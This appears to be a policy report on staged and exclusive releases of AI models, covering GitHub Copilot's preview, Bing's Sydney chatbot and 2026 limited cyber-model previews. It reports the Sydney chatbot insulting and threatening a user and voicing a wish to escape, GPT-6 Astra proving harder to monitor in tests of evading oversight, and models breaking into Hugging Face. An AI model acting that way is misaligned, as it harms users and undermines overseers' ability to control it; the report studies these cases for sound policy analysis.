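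OpenAI formally decides whether to delay a launch, but it may not be entirely free to do so. The CMA began looking into OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft may have played an important part in his return. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft could not appoint a director, and OpenAI had become less dependent on it for computing power. Altman might still hesitate to delay a model that Microsoft was waiting for if he owed his job partly to Microsoft's support.

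The CMA had no power to review the partnership as a merger because it found no change of control. It stressed that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It had worried that Microsoft, if it gained control, could keep OpenAI's best models from rivals that sell cloud services or office software. The CMA did not consider how withholding the models would affect safety.

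FTC staff found that some partners had a right to be consulted, or to hear of important decisions in advance. A partner could use such rights to ask for more testing before a launch, or to object to a delay. How often any partner did either is not public, and the staff note only that companies had used these rights to varying degrees. The staff did not set out to measure safety, and described their report as neither a legal nor an economic analysis.

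## What happened when Microsoft had OpenAI's models first

Microsoft built two well-known products on OpenAI's models and released them very differently. It kept GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in a limited preview for a year. It launched the Bing chatbot eleven weeks after a user complained that a test version was insulting her.

### The Copilot preview

On 29 June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, announced a "technical preview" of Copilot, a tool that suggests the next line or a whole function as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Programmers had to sign up, and places were limited (GitHub, 2021).

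On the day of the announcement, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote that the company would expand Copilot and charge for it later, provided that the preview went "well", but he didn't define "well" in the post (quoted in Visual Studio Magazine, 2021).

GitHub opened Copilot to all individual developers on 21 June 2022, for $10 a month. By then, according to GitHub (2022), more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview and accepted over three billion lines of its code. The waiting list slowed Copilot's spread in the first months, but by the end the preview had more users than many general releases.

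A Copilot suggestion could do little until a programmer accepted it. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reports GitHub's finding that users accepted 26% of suggestions. That figure measures usefulness but is little help in judging safety, because a programmer may accept working code that lets an attacker in.

### Copied code and insecure code

Before the preview began, GitHub checked how often Copilot copied code from its training data, which could expose users to copyright claims. Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work, and the check covered 453,780 of its Python suggestions. A program picked out 473 that overlapped substantially with the training data, and an engineer sorted these by hand. Most were repeats, standard lists or routine ways of doing a common task, but 41 were real copies, or about one for every ten weeks that a programmer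 used the tool, as GitHub (2021) reported that August.

At that rate, a million people writing Python with Copilot would receive about 100,000 copied passages a week. A trial with 300 people was enough to find the problem because it was fairly common and somebody was looking for it.

Copying mostly happened near the beginning of a file, when the model had little context, so GitHub stopped Copilot from making suggestions until a file had a minimum amount of content. In June 2022, the month of general release, GitHub also let users block any suggestion of 150 or more characters that matched public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022).

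Outside researchers did the main work on another fault, insecure code. In August 2021, two months into the preview, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested how often Copilot wrote it. They prepared 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap where a careless programmer might introduce a security flaw. One was a login page that had to look up a user in a database. If the code puts whatever the visitor types directly into the database command, an attacker can type commands instead of a name.

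The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to fill each gap, then looked for the weakness with GitHub's scanning software or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot's first suggestion, which a beginner is most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 39% of cases.

The 40% figure comes from tasks the researchers had deliberately chosen as risky, so it doesn't show how much of Copilot's code was insecure overall. They also didn't check whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit them, and they didn't give the same tasks to human programmers. But the weaknesses did reach real software. A later study, cited in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023), found them in over 35% of the Copilot code it examined in public projects.

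GitHub therefore had ten months between the study and general release to respond. It already advised users in its documentation to combine Copilot with testing and security tools, but it did not add a filter to block common insecure patterns until February 2023, eight months after general release (GitHub, 2023). The filter targets passwords written into code, database commands an attacker can alter, and file paths an attacker can redirect.

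Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part of the experiment with a later version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable code fell from 36.5% to 27.3%, but the change varied widely between weaknesses. The table groups their results for some of them.

| Weakness | Vulnerable in the preview | Vulnerable in the later version | Named as a target of GitHub's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords written into the code | 20% | 0% | Yes |
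| File paths an attacker can redirect | 40% | 12% | Yes |
| Database commands an attacker can alter | 58% | 44% | Yes |
| Uploads of dangerous files | 51% | 33% | No |
| Missing login checks | 29% | 48% | No |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 29% | 61% | No |

All three weaknesses that GitHub named became less common, which suggests that the filter helped, although GitHub had also upgraded the model. Two of the others became more common. Each row is based on only 25 to 68 programs, and the two studies removed duplicates differently, so small changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

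One likely reason GitHub dealt with copying before general release and insecure code afterwards is that copying was easier to fix, since software can compare two texts more easily than it can judge whether an unfinished program is safe. The incentives also differed, because copyright owners could sue GitHub over copied code, whereas insecure code mostly harms the programmer's employer and its customers, who may never learn that Copilot wrote it.

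Copilot's list of blocked words, used to screen out offensive text, suggests a similar motive. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of Pearce's co-authors, found 1,170 entries on it. He comments in NYU's *Banned* that some seem meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

The preview's size contributed little to either discovery. A trial with a few hundred employees revealed the copying, and five researchers found the insecure code using 89 test programs. Opening the preview to outsiders helped because Pearce and colleagues could start testing the tool ten months before everyone could buy it.

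### How current coding models compare

These results are now out of date. Codex could complete a function, while current models write and test large programs and make fewer security mistakes on comparable tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each and no mention of security in the prompts. Among the newest large models tested, the share of programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was about 17 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4o, released in 2024, but no better than that of GPT-5.

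The 13% is not directly comparable with Pearce's 40%, because Pearce and colleagues counted programs whether or not they worked. Veracode, a security company, found less progress. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models introduced a risky weakness in about 44% of tasks, hardly better than before. Veracode sells tools for finding such weaknesses, but its result illustrates how heavily the rate depends on the choice of tasks.

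One of the faults that Pearce and colleagues noticed in 2021 persists in current coding agents. When they added a vulnerable database function to one of their test programs, nearly all of Copilot's suggestions became vulnerable too. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found the same tendency in agents including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). They gave agents identical tasks in real software projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure.

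When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the weakness 70% of the time, so a routine check before accepting the code could catch many of these mistakes. Such a check matters more now than in 2021. Programmers often let an agent write a whole feature and review less of the result, so total harm can grow even while the rate of mistakes falls.

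### A complaint about Sydney

Work on the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft called Sydney internally, began well before its launch. Microsoft said in a statement quoted in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Digital Trends also mentions reports of a test in Indonesia.

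On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Microsoft's chatbot, Sydney, had become rude after she compared it with a robot named Sofia. When she said she might report it, it answered that nobody would listen to or believe her, and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled those other users saw three months later.

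Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The support worker who replied was not sure what the complaint meant and asked whether it was about Bing.

A user had noticed the fault, blamed the right product and described the problem publicly and in detail. Most faults never get that far (see the earlier discussion of the recognition rate). The complaint still achieved nothing, apparently because the person who read it had not heard of the test and did not pass it to anyone who had.

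In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote that the chatbot Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Until then, he had apparently taken the lack of recognised complaints as evidence that Sydney behaved well.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. According to several accounts, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

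*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's board of directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. According to the same summary, Altman also didn't tell the directors about the unapproved test in India.

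An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, describes how one director, Tasha McCauley, found out. As she was leaving a board meeting where Altman had briefed the directors for hours, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

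Accounts differ on which model Microsoft used. The *New Yorker* passage refers to an early version of ChatGPT, while Hagey's account names GPT-4. Microsoft's February 2023 statement mentioned only "earlier models". In June 2024, Microsoft told the *New York Times* that the tests in India had not used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it corrected itself, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in answers from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards.

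This correction settles most of the dispute about the review, but it does not show which model insulted the user in November. Sydney had been running for a long time, and only some of its answers came from the new model, so the complaint and the breach may involve different versions of the chatbot.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI tried to prevent the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian report on the investigation, says that OpenAI reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. It also says that nobody told OpenAI's leaders about the test at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, but the report does not explain this. The warning is therefore weaker evidence than the missing approval.

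The test came up again in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner and McCauley were among the witnesses (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified about growing doubts that OpenAI's non-profit board had meaningful oversight of the company's commercial arm (Piedmont Exedra). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India test as one of the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

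Another witness said that the model had posed no great risk, but that the breach set a bad precedent. This seems fair. An early GPT-4 could insult people and give wrong answers, but it had little ability to act on its own. However, a company that skips a review because the model seems harmless is relying on a judgment that the review was meant to check.

The companies' joint safety board was the kind of checkpoint a staged rollout needs. But Microsoft could run OpenAI's models on its own computers, so the board probably had no technical means of blocking a test. It relied on Microsoft to submit the model for review, and on OpenAI's management to tell its directors if Microsoft did not.

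### The launch of February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited set of users, with a waiting list for others. Newspapers described it as powered by ChatGPT. On 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4 to its own paying customers, Microsoft revealed that Bing had been using the model since the launch. Microsoft therefore had GPT-4 in public use about five weeks before OpenAI did.

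Within days, users were publishing hostile or bizarre conversations. In the best known, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him. It also claimed he was not happily married. The newspaper printed the story on its front page.

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 a day. Jordi Ribas, who ran the search team, said that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model and produce a tone Microsoft had not intended. The chatbot also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

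The limits made the hostile conversations much rarer by changing how Bing used the model, but the model itself stayed the same. Any other company that built a chatbot on GPT-4 would have had to find its own way to prevent similar behaviour, or learn from Microsoft's.

The table compares the Copilot preview, the tests in India and the Bing launch against the four conditions of a staged rollout.

| Condition | Copilot preview | Sydney tests in India | Bing launch |
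|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is capped | Yes, though the cap rose above a million | Unknown | Yes, at first |
| Records reach people who can judge them | Yes for copied code, and outsiders supplied the rest | No, at least for the November complaint | Yes, partly through the press |
| Someone can stop the next stage | GitHub's management | The safety board on paper, Microsoft in practice | Microsoft |
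| That person loses nothing by stopping | No | Doubtful, since both companies wanted the product | No |

None of the three met the last condition. Copilot came closest to meeting the other three conditions, but its results didn't have to reach any published standard before general release.

### Did finding the fault require a public launch?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the best defence of the Bing launch. He told Roose that such faults "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and welcomed the discussion taking place in the open. On this view, the launch worked as a staged rollout should. A limited group of users found a fault that Microsoft's testers had missed, and Microsoft contained it within ten days, before Bing reached everyone. The hostile conversations unsettled people, which is far less harmful than a wrong dose of medicine or a stolen password.

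Microsoft had also run some checks before launch. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, engineers and policy specialists had studied the potential harms together and built new ways of measuring them.

The November complaint weakens this defence. Scott may be right that only real use could reveal the fault, but if the forum post is authentic, real use had already revealed it 76 days before the public launch in February, in a test that hardly anyone outside India knew about.

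The report that the chatbot threatened and insulted people was a good reason to test the new model for the same behaviour. This holds even if, as Microsoft could reply, the complaint probably concerned an earlier model and a better one might not have the same fault. If the new model turned hostile in only one in 1,000 long, argumentative conversations, then by the rule of three, testers would have had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 of them. Fifty testers could have held that many in a few days, at little cost.

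Microsoft had another reason to expect trouble. In 2016 it released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and took it offline in less than 24 hours, after users got it to write racist and sexist messages. Matsakis argues that executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots go wrong when users provoke them.

The unfavourable reading is therefore better supported about when Microsoft could have known, although the favourable one is right about how quickly it acted once it did know. The two periods differed mainly in who was watching. In November a support worker had to understand an unfamiliar product, while in February journalists and thousands of users were looking for strange behaviour and Microsoft's share price was at stake. An exclusive partner that wants to learn from a small test needs to replace that public attention with its own staff who know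 the product and search for complaints about it.

### Google's response and the role of ChatGPT

Microsoft was the partner in both cases, so exclusivity alone can't explain why Copilot spent a year in preview and Bing only weeks. Competitive pressure may explain part of the difference. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues described Copilot as the largest and most capable tool of its kind, and with that lead GitHub had little reason to hurry. Bing was a small search engine competing with Google, and ChatGPT's popularity had just shown how many people wanted a chatbot.

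Google was also in a hurry. The AI expert Gary Marcus, quoted by Mollman, thought Microsoft had ignored the November warning and forced Google to abandon its caution to compete. The order of events supports only part of this claim.

In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January 2023 the paper reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. At first only selected testers could use Bard. On 21 March Google began admitting people from a waiting list in the United States and Britain.

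Google had decided to accept more risk before anyone outside Microsoft's tests could use GPT-4 in Bing. The most likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had opened to the general public, whereas Bing's chatbot began with a waiting list. So a product that wasn't exclusive to Microsoft seems to have started the race.

Bing may still have influenced when Google announced Bard. Newspapers had reported in January that Microsoft planned to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and Google probably wanted to announce Bard first. Search was Google's main business, so a chatbot inside a rival search engine threatened it more directly than one on a separate website. The effect on Google's testing is harder to judge. Google kept some of its caution despite the competition, releasing Bard in steps and opening the waiting list six weeks after the announcement.

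The effect of exclusivity depends on what would have happened if every search company could have used GPT-4 in February. Google would have faced several improved rivals instead of one, and might have hurried just as much. Microsoft's exclusive access may have made Bing a more serious threat, but it also kept the model out of other search engines.

The wider partnership had a larger effect than those five weeks of exclusive use. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes how Microsoft's billions helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. A deal can thus put pressure on rivals by funding a product that everyone can use, even if the partner's exclusive product has few users.

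## Limited previews for several partners in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave several of their strongest models to groups of organisations before the public could use them. These limited previews are the closest comparison with exclusive access for one partner, although their main purpose was different. Microsoft used GPT-4 to improve a search engine, while Anthropic and OpenAI wanted most of the 2026 partners to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

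### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

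The partners received the model for defensive work, not as a product to sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete in cloud computing, all had it at the same time. As a result, no partner had a commercial lead to protect or a reason to launch something early.

Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, rather than on Mythos Preview itself. With this approach, a developer can test its safeguards on a weaker model with many users while giving the stronger one to only a few organisations, and it does not need an exclusive partner.

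On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

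One week later, 63 days after the project began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Fable 5 passes sensitive questions about cybersecurity to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

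Sending risky questions to a weaker model may be easier than building a filter that can tell attackers from defenders, which could explain how Anthropic was ready so soon. But the Glasswing announcements had set no measurable standard for a general release, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards had become strong enough or Anthropic had accepted more risk.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

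The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, after about six weeks, according to Anthropic's progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

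Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used the model to search more than 1,000 such projects. The table shows what had happened to the flaws the model rated as serious.

| Stage by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
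| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts flaws of every severity and gets 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports, or 6%. Anthropic had already given a partial explanation for the low rate, saying that many reports were recent, that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers repaired flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had also told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

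Outsiders had trouble checking the results. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that "almost none" of the flaws had a fix and that something about the data seemed "fishy". He also disputed that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. Anthropic kept details secret until users were protected, as is usual in the industry. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means others have to take Anthropic's totals on trust. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months. It found many discrepancies, as well as misleading dates that resulted from Anthropic updating the ledger only twice. It still considered such AI tools very valuable.

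Mozilla's figure is stronger evidence than Anthropic's totals, because Mozilla owns the browser and reported the repairs itself. Companies could also repair flaws faster than volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they controlled. Early access is therefore most useful to organisations that have both their own code and the staff to repair it. For others, it may mainly produce a longer list of known flaws, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

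### Unauthorised use through a contractor

A small group outside the project, in a private online chat, gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day, 7 April, according to a Bloomberg report described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

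The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. A person familiar with the matter said the group had not used it for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic began investigating what it called a report of access through a supplier's systems, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic's wording suggests that it may have learned of the problem from journalists. If so, its monitoring had missed two weeks of unauthorized use.

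David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that each new partner made a leak more likely. Arithmetic supports his second point. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 1% with one partner, about 40% with 50 and 87% with 200.

This is an advantage of having a single partner, but exclusivity would not have prevented the leak. The group got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, and a developer with one exclusive partner has contractors too. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the evidence shows only that getting in was easier than it should have been.

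### OpenAI's previews

OpenAI ran a continuing programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for people who defend computer systems. In April it expanded the programme from a small pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. They could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary version. Banks, cloud companies, chip makers and security firms took part, and British and American government evaluators also received access (VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*).

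OpenAI limited its more capable versions to smaller groups. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In June it released an improved version, at first only to about 30 partners in the Daybreak programme, according to CyberMaterial. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. Many defenders had found that ordinary models refused their legitimate requests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). OpenAI set no date for the general release of these versions because it intended to keep them restricted.

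The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to a staged rollout. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 partners through its API and its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still work normally. Software checked answers as the model wrote them. In risky cases the software could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and repeated warnings could lead to a review of the whole account. Human testers continued to look for weaknesses during the preview.

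OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Its safeguards then blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A user whose request was blocked could easily retry it on a weaker model. Complaints from preview partners may have prompted this option, but OpenAI did not credit them when introducing it.

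A 13-day preview with 20 partners can reveal only fairly common faults. If each partner had 500 people using the model daily, the preview would produce 130,000 user-days. By the rule of three, even if no one saw a fault in that time, one could still occur as often as once in 43,000 user-days, or about 2,300 times a day among 100 million daily users. If people recognised only 1% of cases, the preview would be about as informative as 1,300 fully checked user-days.

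OpenAI learned about some common faults in GPT-5.6 Sol without exposing anyone to the model. It took past ChatGPT conversations between GPT-5.5 and consenting users, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each. A program then looked for answers that broke OpenAI's rules. The method predicted, for example, that the share of answers with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, while the share of unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI tested the method by having GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

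Such a simulation draws on a much broader sample of users than 20 partners could provide. But it does not show how people act on an answer, and replaying the end of a text conversation reveals little about how an agent behaves when it works for hours inside a company's systems. A preview is more useful for studying both.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was more dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. It also slowed the release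 to do more safety testing.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers kept access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

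| Preview | Partners | Who chose them | Time until general release | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50, later about 200 | Anthropic, which worked with the US government on the expansion | 63 days, for a version with more safeguards | Anthropic's decision |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders, about 30 partners for the June update | OpenAI | None planned | A newer version followed in August |
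| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 | OpenAI proposed names and the US government approved them | 13 days | Government permission |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of Daybreak organisations | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval | A few days, as planned | OpenAI's schedule |

With both Fable 5 and Astra, the developer released most of the model's abilities to the public and restricted only the most dangerous ones. This reduces exposure by limiting what most people can do with the model rather than how many people can use it. An exclusive licence is cruder because it denies rival firms even the harmless abilities, while the partner's customers may get the dangerous ones.

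Restricting abilities works only for dangers that the developer already knows about. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. That problem also affected ordinary customers within days of the first release.

### How the US government came to approve partners

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to create a framework for reviewing powerful models. Companies could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had first banned foreign nationals from using the models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic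 restored access to Fable 5 at the end of June, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two sides had worked to ensure its "alignment" with American interests.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages during this dispute. The Information reported that Altman told employees the government would approve access "customer by customer". In practice, OpenAI submitted names and the government responded. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the general release in July also depended on the government's consent.

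The administration wanted to keep the models' cyber abilities away from criminals and hostile states. It also had no commercial stake in an early launch, so it came closer than OpenAI to meeting the fourth condition of a staged rollout, that whoever can stop the next stage loses nothing by stopping it. But a government has its own interests, including political ones, and reviewers focused on national security may give little attention to wrong medical advice or growing dependence on a chatbot.

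OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, though refusing would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The company also wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad.

In July, CNBC's sources said the government was now deciding which organisations could join both Glasswing and Daybreak, under a programme called Gold Eagle, while the White House maintained that participation was voluntary (Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Companies wanted to become "trusted partners", with access to the best models before the public. By September this status was perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, although the criteria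 were unclear.

The administration finished its review framework on 1 August but did not publish it. It showed the document to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In a letter, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's publication, arguing that secrecy favours the largest developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Two days after the letter became public, CBS News reported that the framework was still secret.

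Limited previews can favor large firms. A large developer that has read the rules can prepare its next model for review, while a small one has to guess. A large customer on the trusted list can also start building products weeks before unlisted competitors. This head start resembles the one from an exclusive deal, except that several firms share it. It could make those firms hurry to use their lead.

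Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. Critics also warned that the government could favour some companies and that those it rejected would have no way to appeal. Secret criteria are also bad for safety, because companies may find it more useful to hire lobbyists than to improve their monitoring. If the government published what partners had to do, such as keeping records and reporting incidents, companies could compete for access by monitoring better.

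### Two reasons to release a model early

A developer may give partners early access to learn about the model, or to let defenders repair their systems before attackers have a similar tool. A few partners can be enough for the first purpose if they use the model in varied ways and pass on what they find, but the second requires giving access to as many owners of important software as possible.

Suppose a hospital depends on 20 programs from different companies, each with a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that a new model could find. The chance that at least one program has such a flaw is

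1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

The chance falls only to 86% if one company has early access and repairs its program, and to 41% if 15 of the 20 companies do. The hospital remains vulnerable as long as some of its suppliers have not searched their code.

A single partner could search other companies' programs for flaws, as Anthropic did for open-source projects. But most companies would hesitate to show their private code to a competitor, and the partner would learn about weaknesses in rival products. Someone would also have to fix the flaws, which Anthropic's experience suggests takes longer than finding them.

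Even Glasswing reached only a small share of those who needed it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools. A preview for 200 participants can help the rest only through repairs that spread, for example when a company fixes an operating system that millions of others use. The risk of leaks limits how far a developer can expand the group, since an attacker could gain access through a single careless member.

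The two purposes also require different versions of the model. Defenders, who are mostly experts, want a version that refuses few requests. To learn what will happen at general release, a developer needs to test the model with ordinary users and the safeguards that the public will have. Nine weeks of expert use of Mythos Preview therefore taught Anthropic a great deal about other companies' software, but probably much less about how Fable 5 would behave with the public.

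The head start was also short. On 7 May, one month after Glasswing began, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. A source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber put it roughly level with Mythos. Many partners would still have been working on their first repairs, since software companies usually allow 90 days between finding a flaw and disclosing it. OpenAI extended the head start by vetting the users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, but a less careful developer could have ended it for everyone by releasing a similar model without safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months.

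### Early customers and resident evaluators

Astra's Daybreak organisations were due to get the model only a few days before other paying customers. That can be enough time to find a crash, a broken filter or a fault that affects many conversations, but it is too little to find harms that are rare or slow to appear. It is also hardly enough for anyone to investigate a complaint and persuade the developer to postpone the next step.

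Evaluators who work inside the developer's offices can start earlier and stay longer. In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, and that it was talking to METR and Redwood Research. Both had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the later announcement named no evaluator and set no terms.

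The terms became clearer in the autumn. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require limited redactions to their reports but cannot block the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). All four can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

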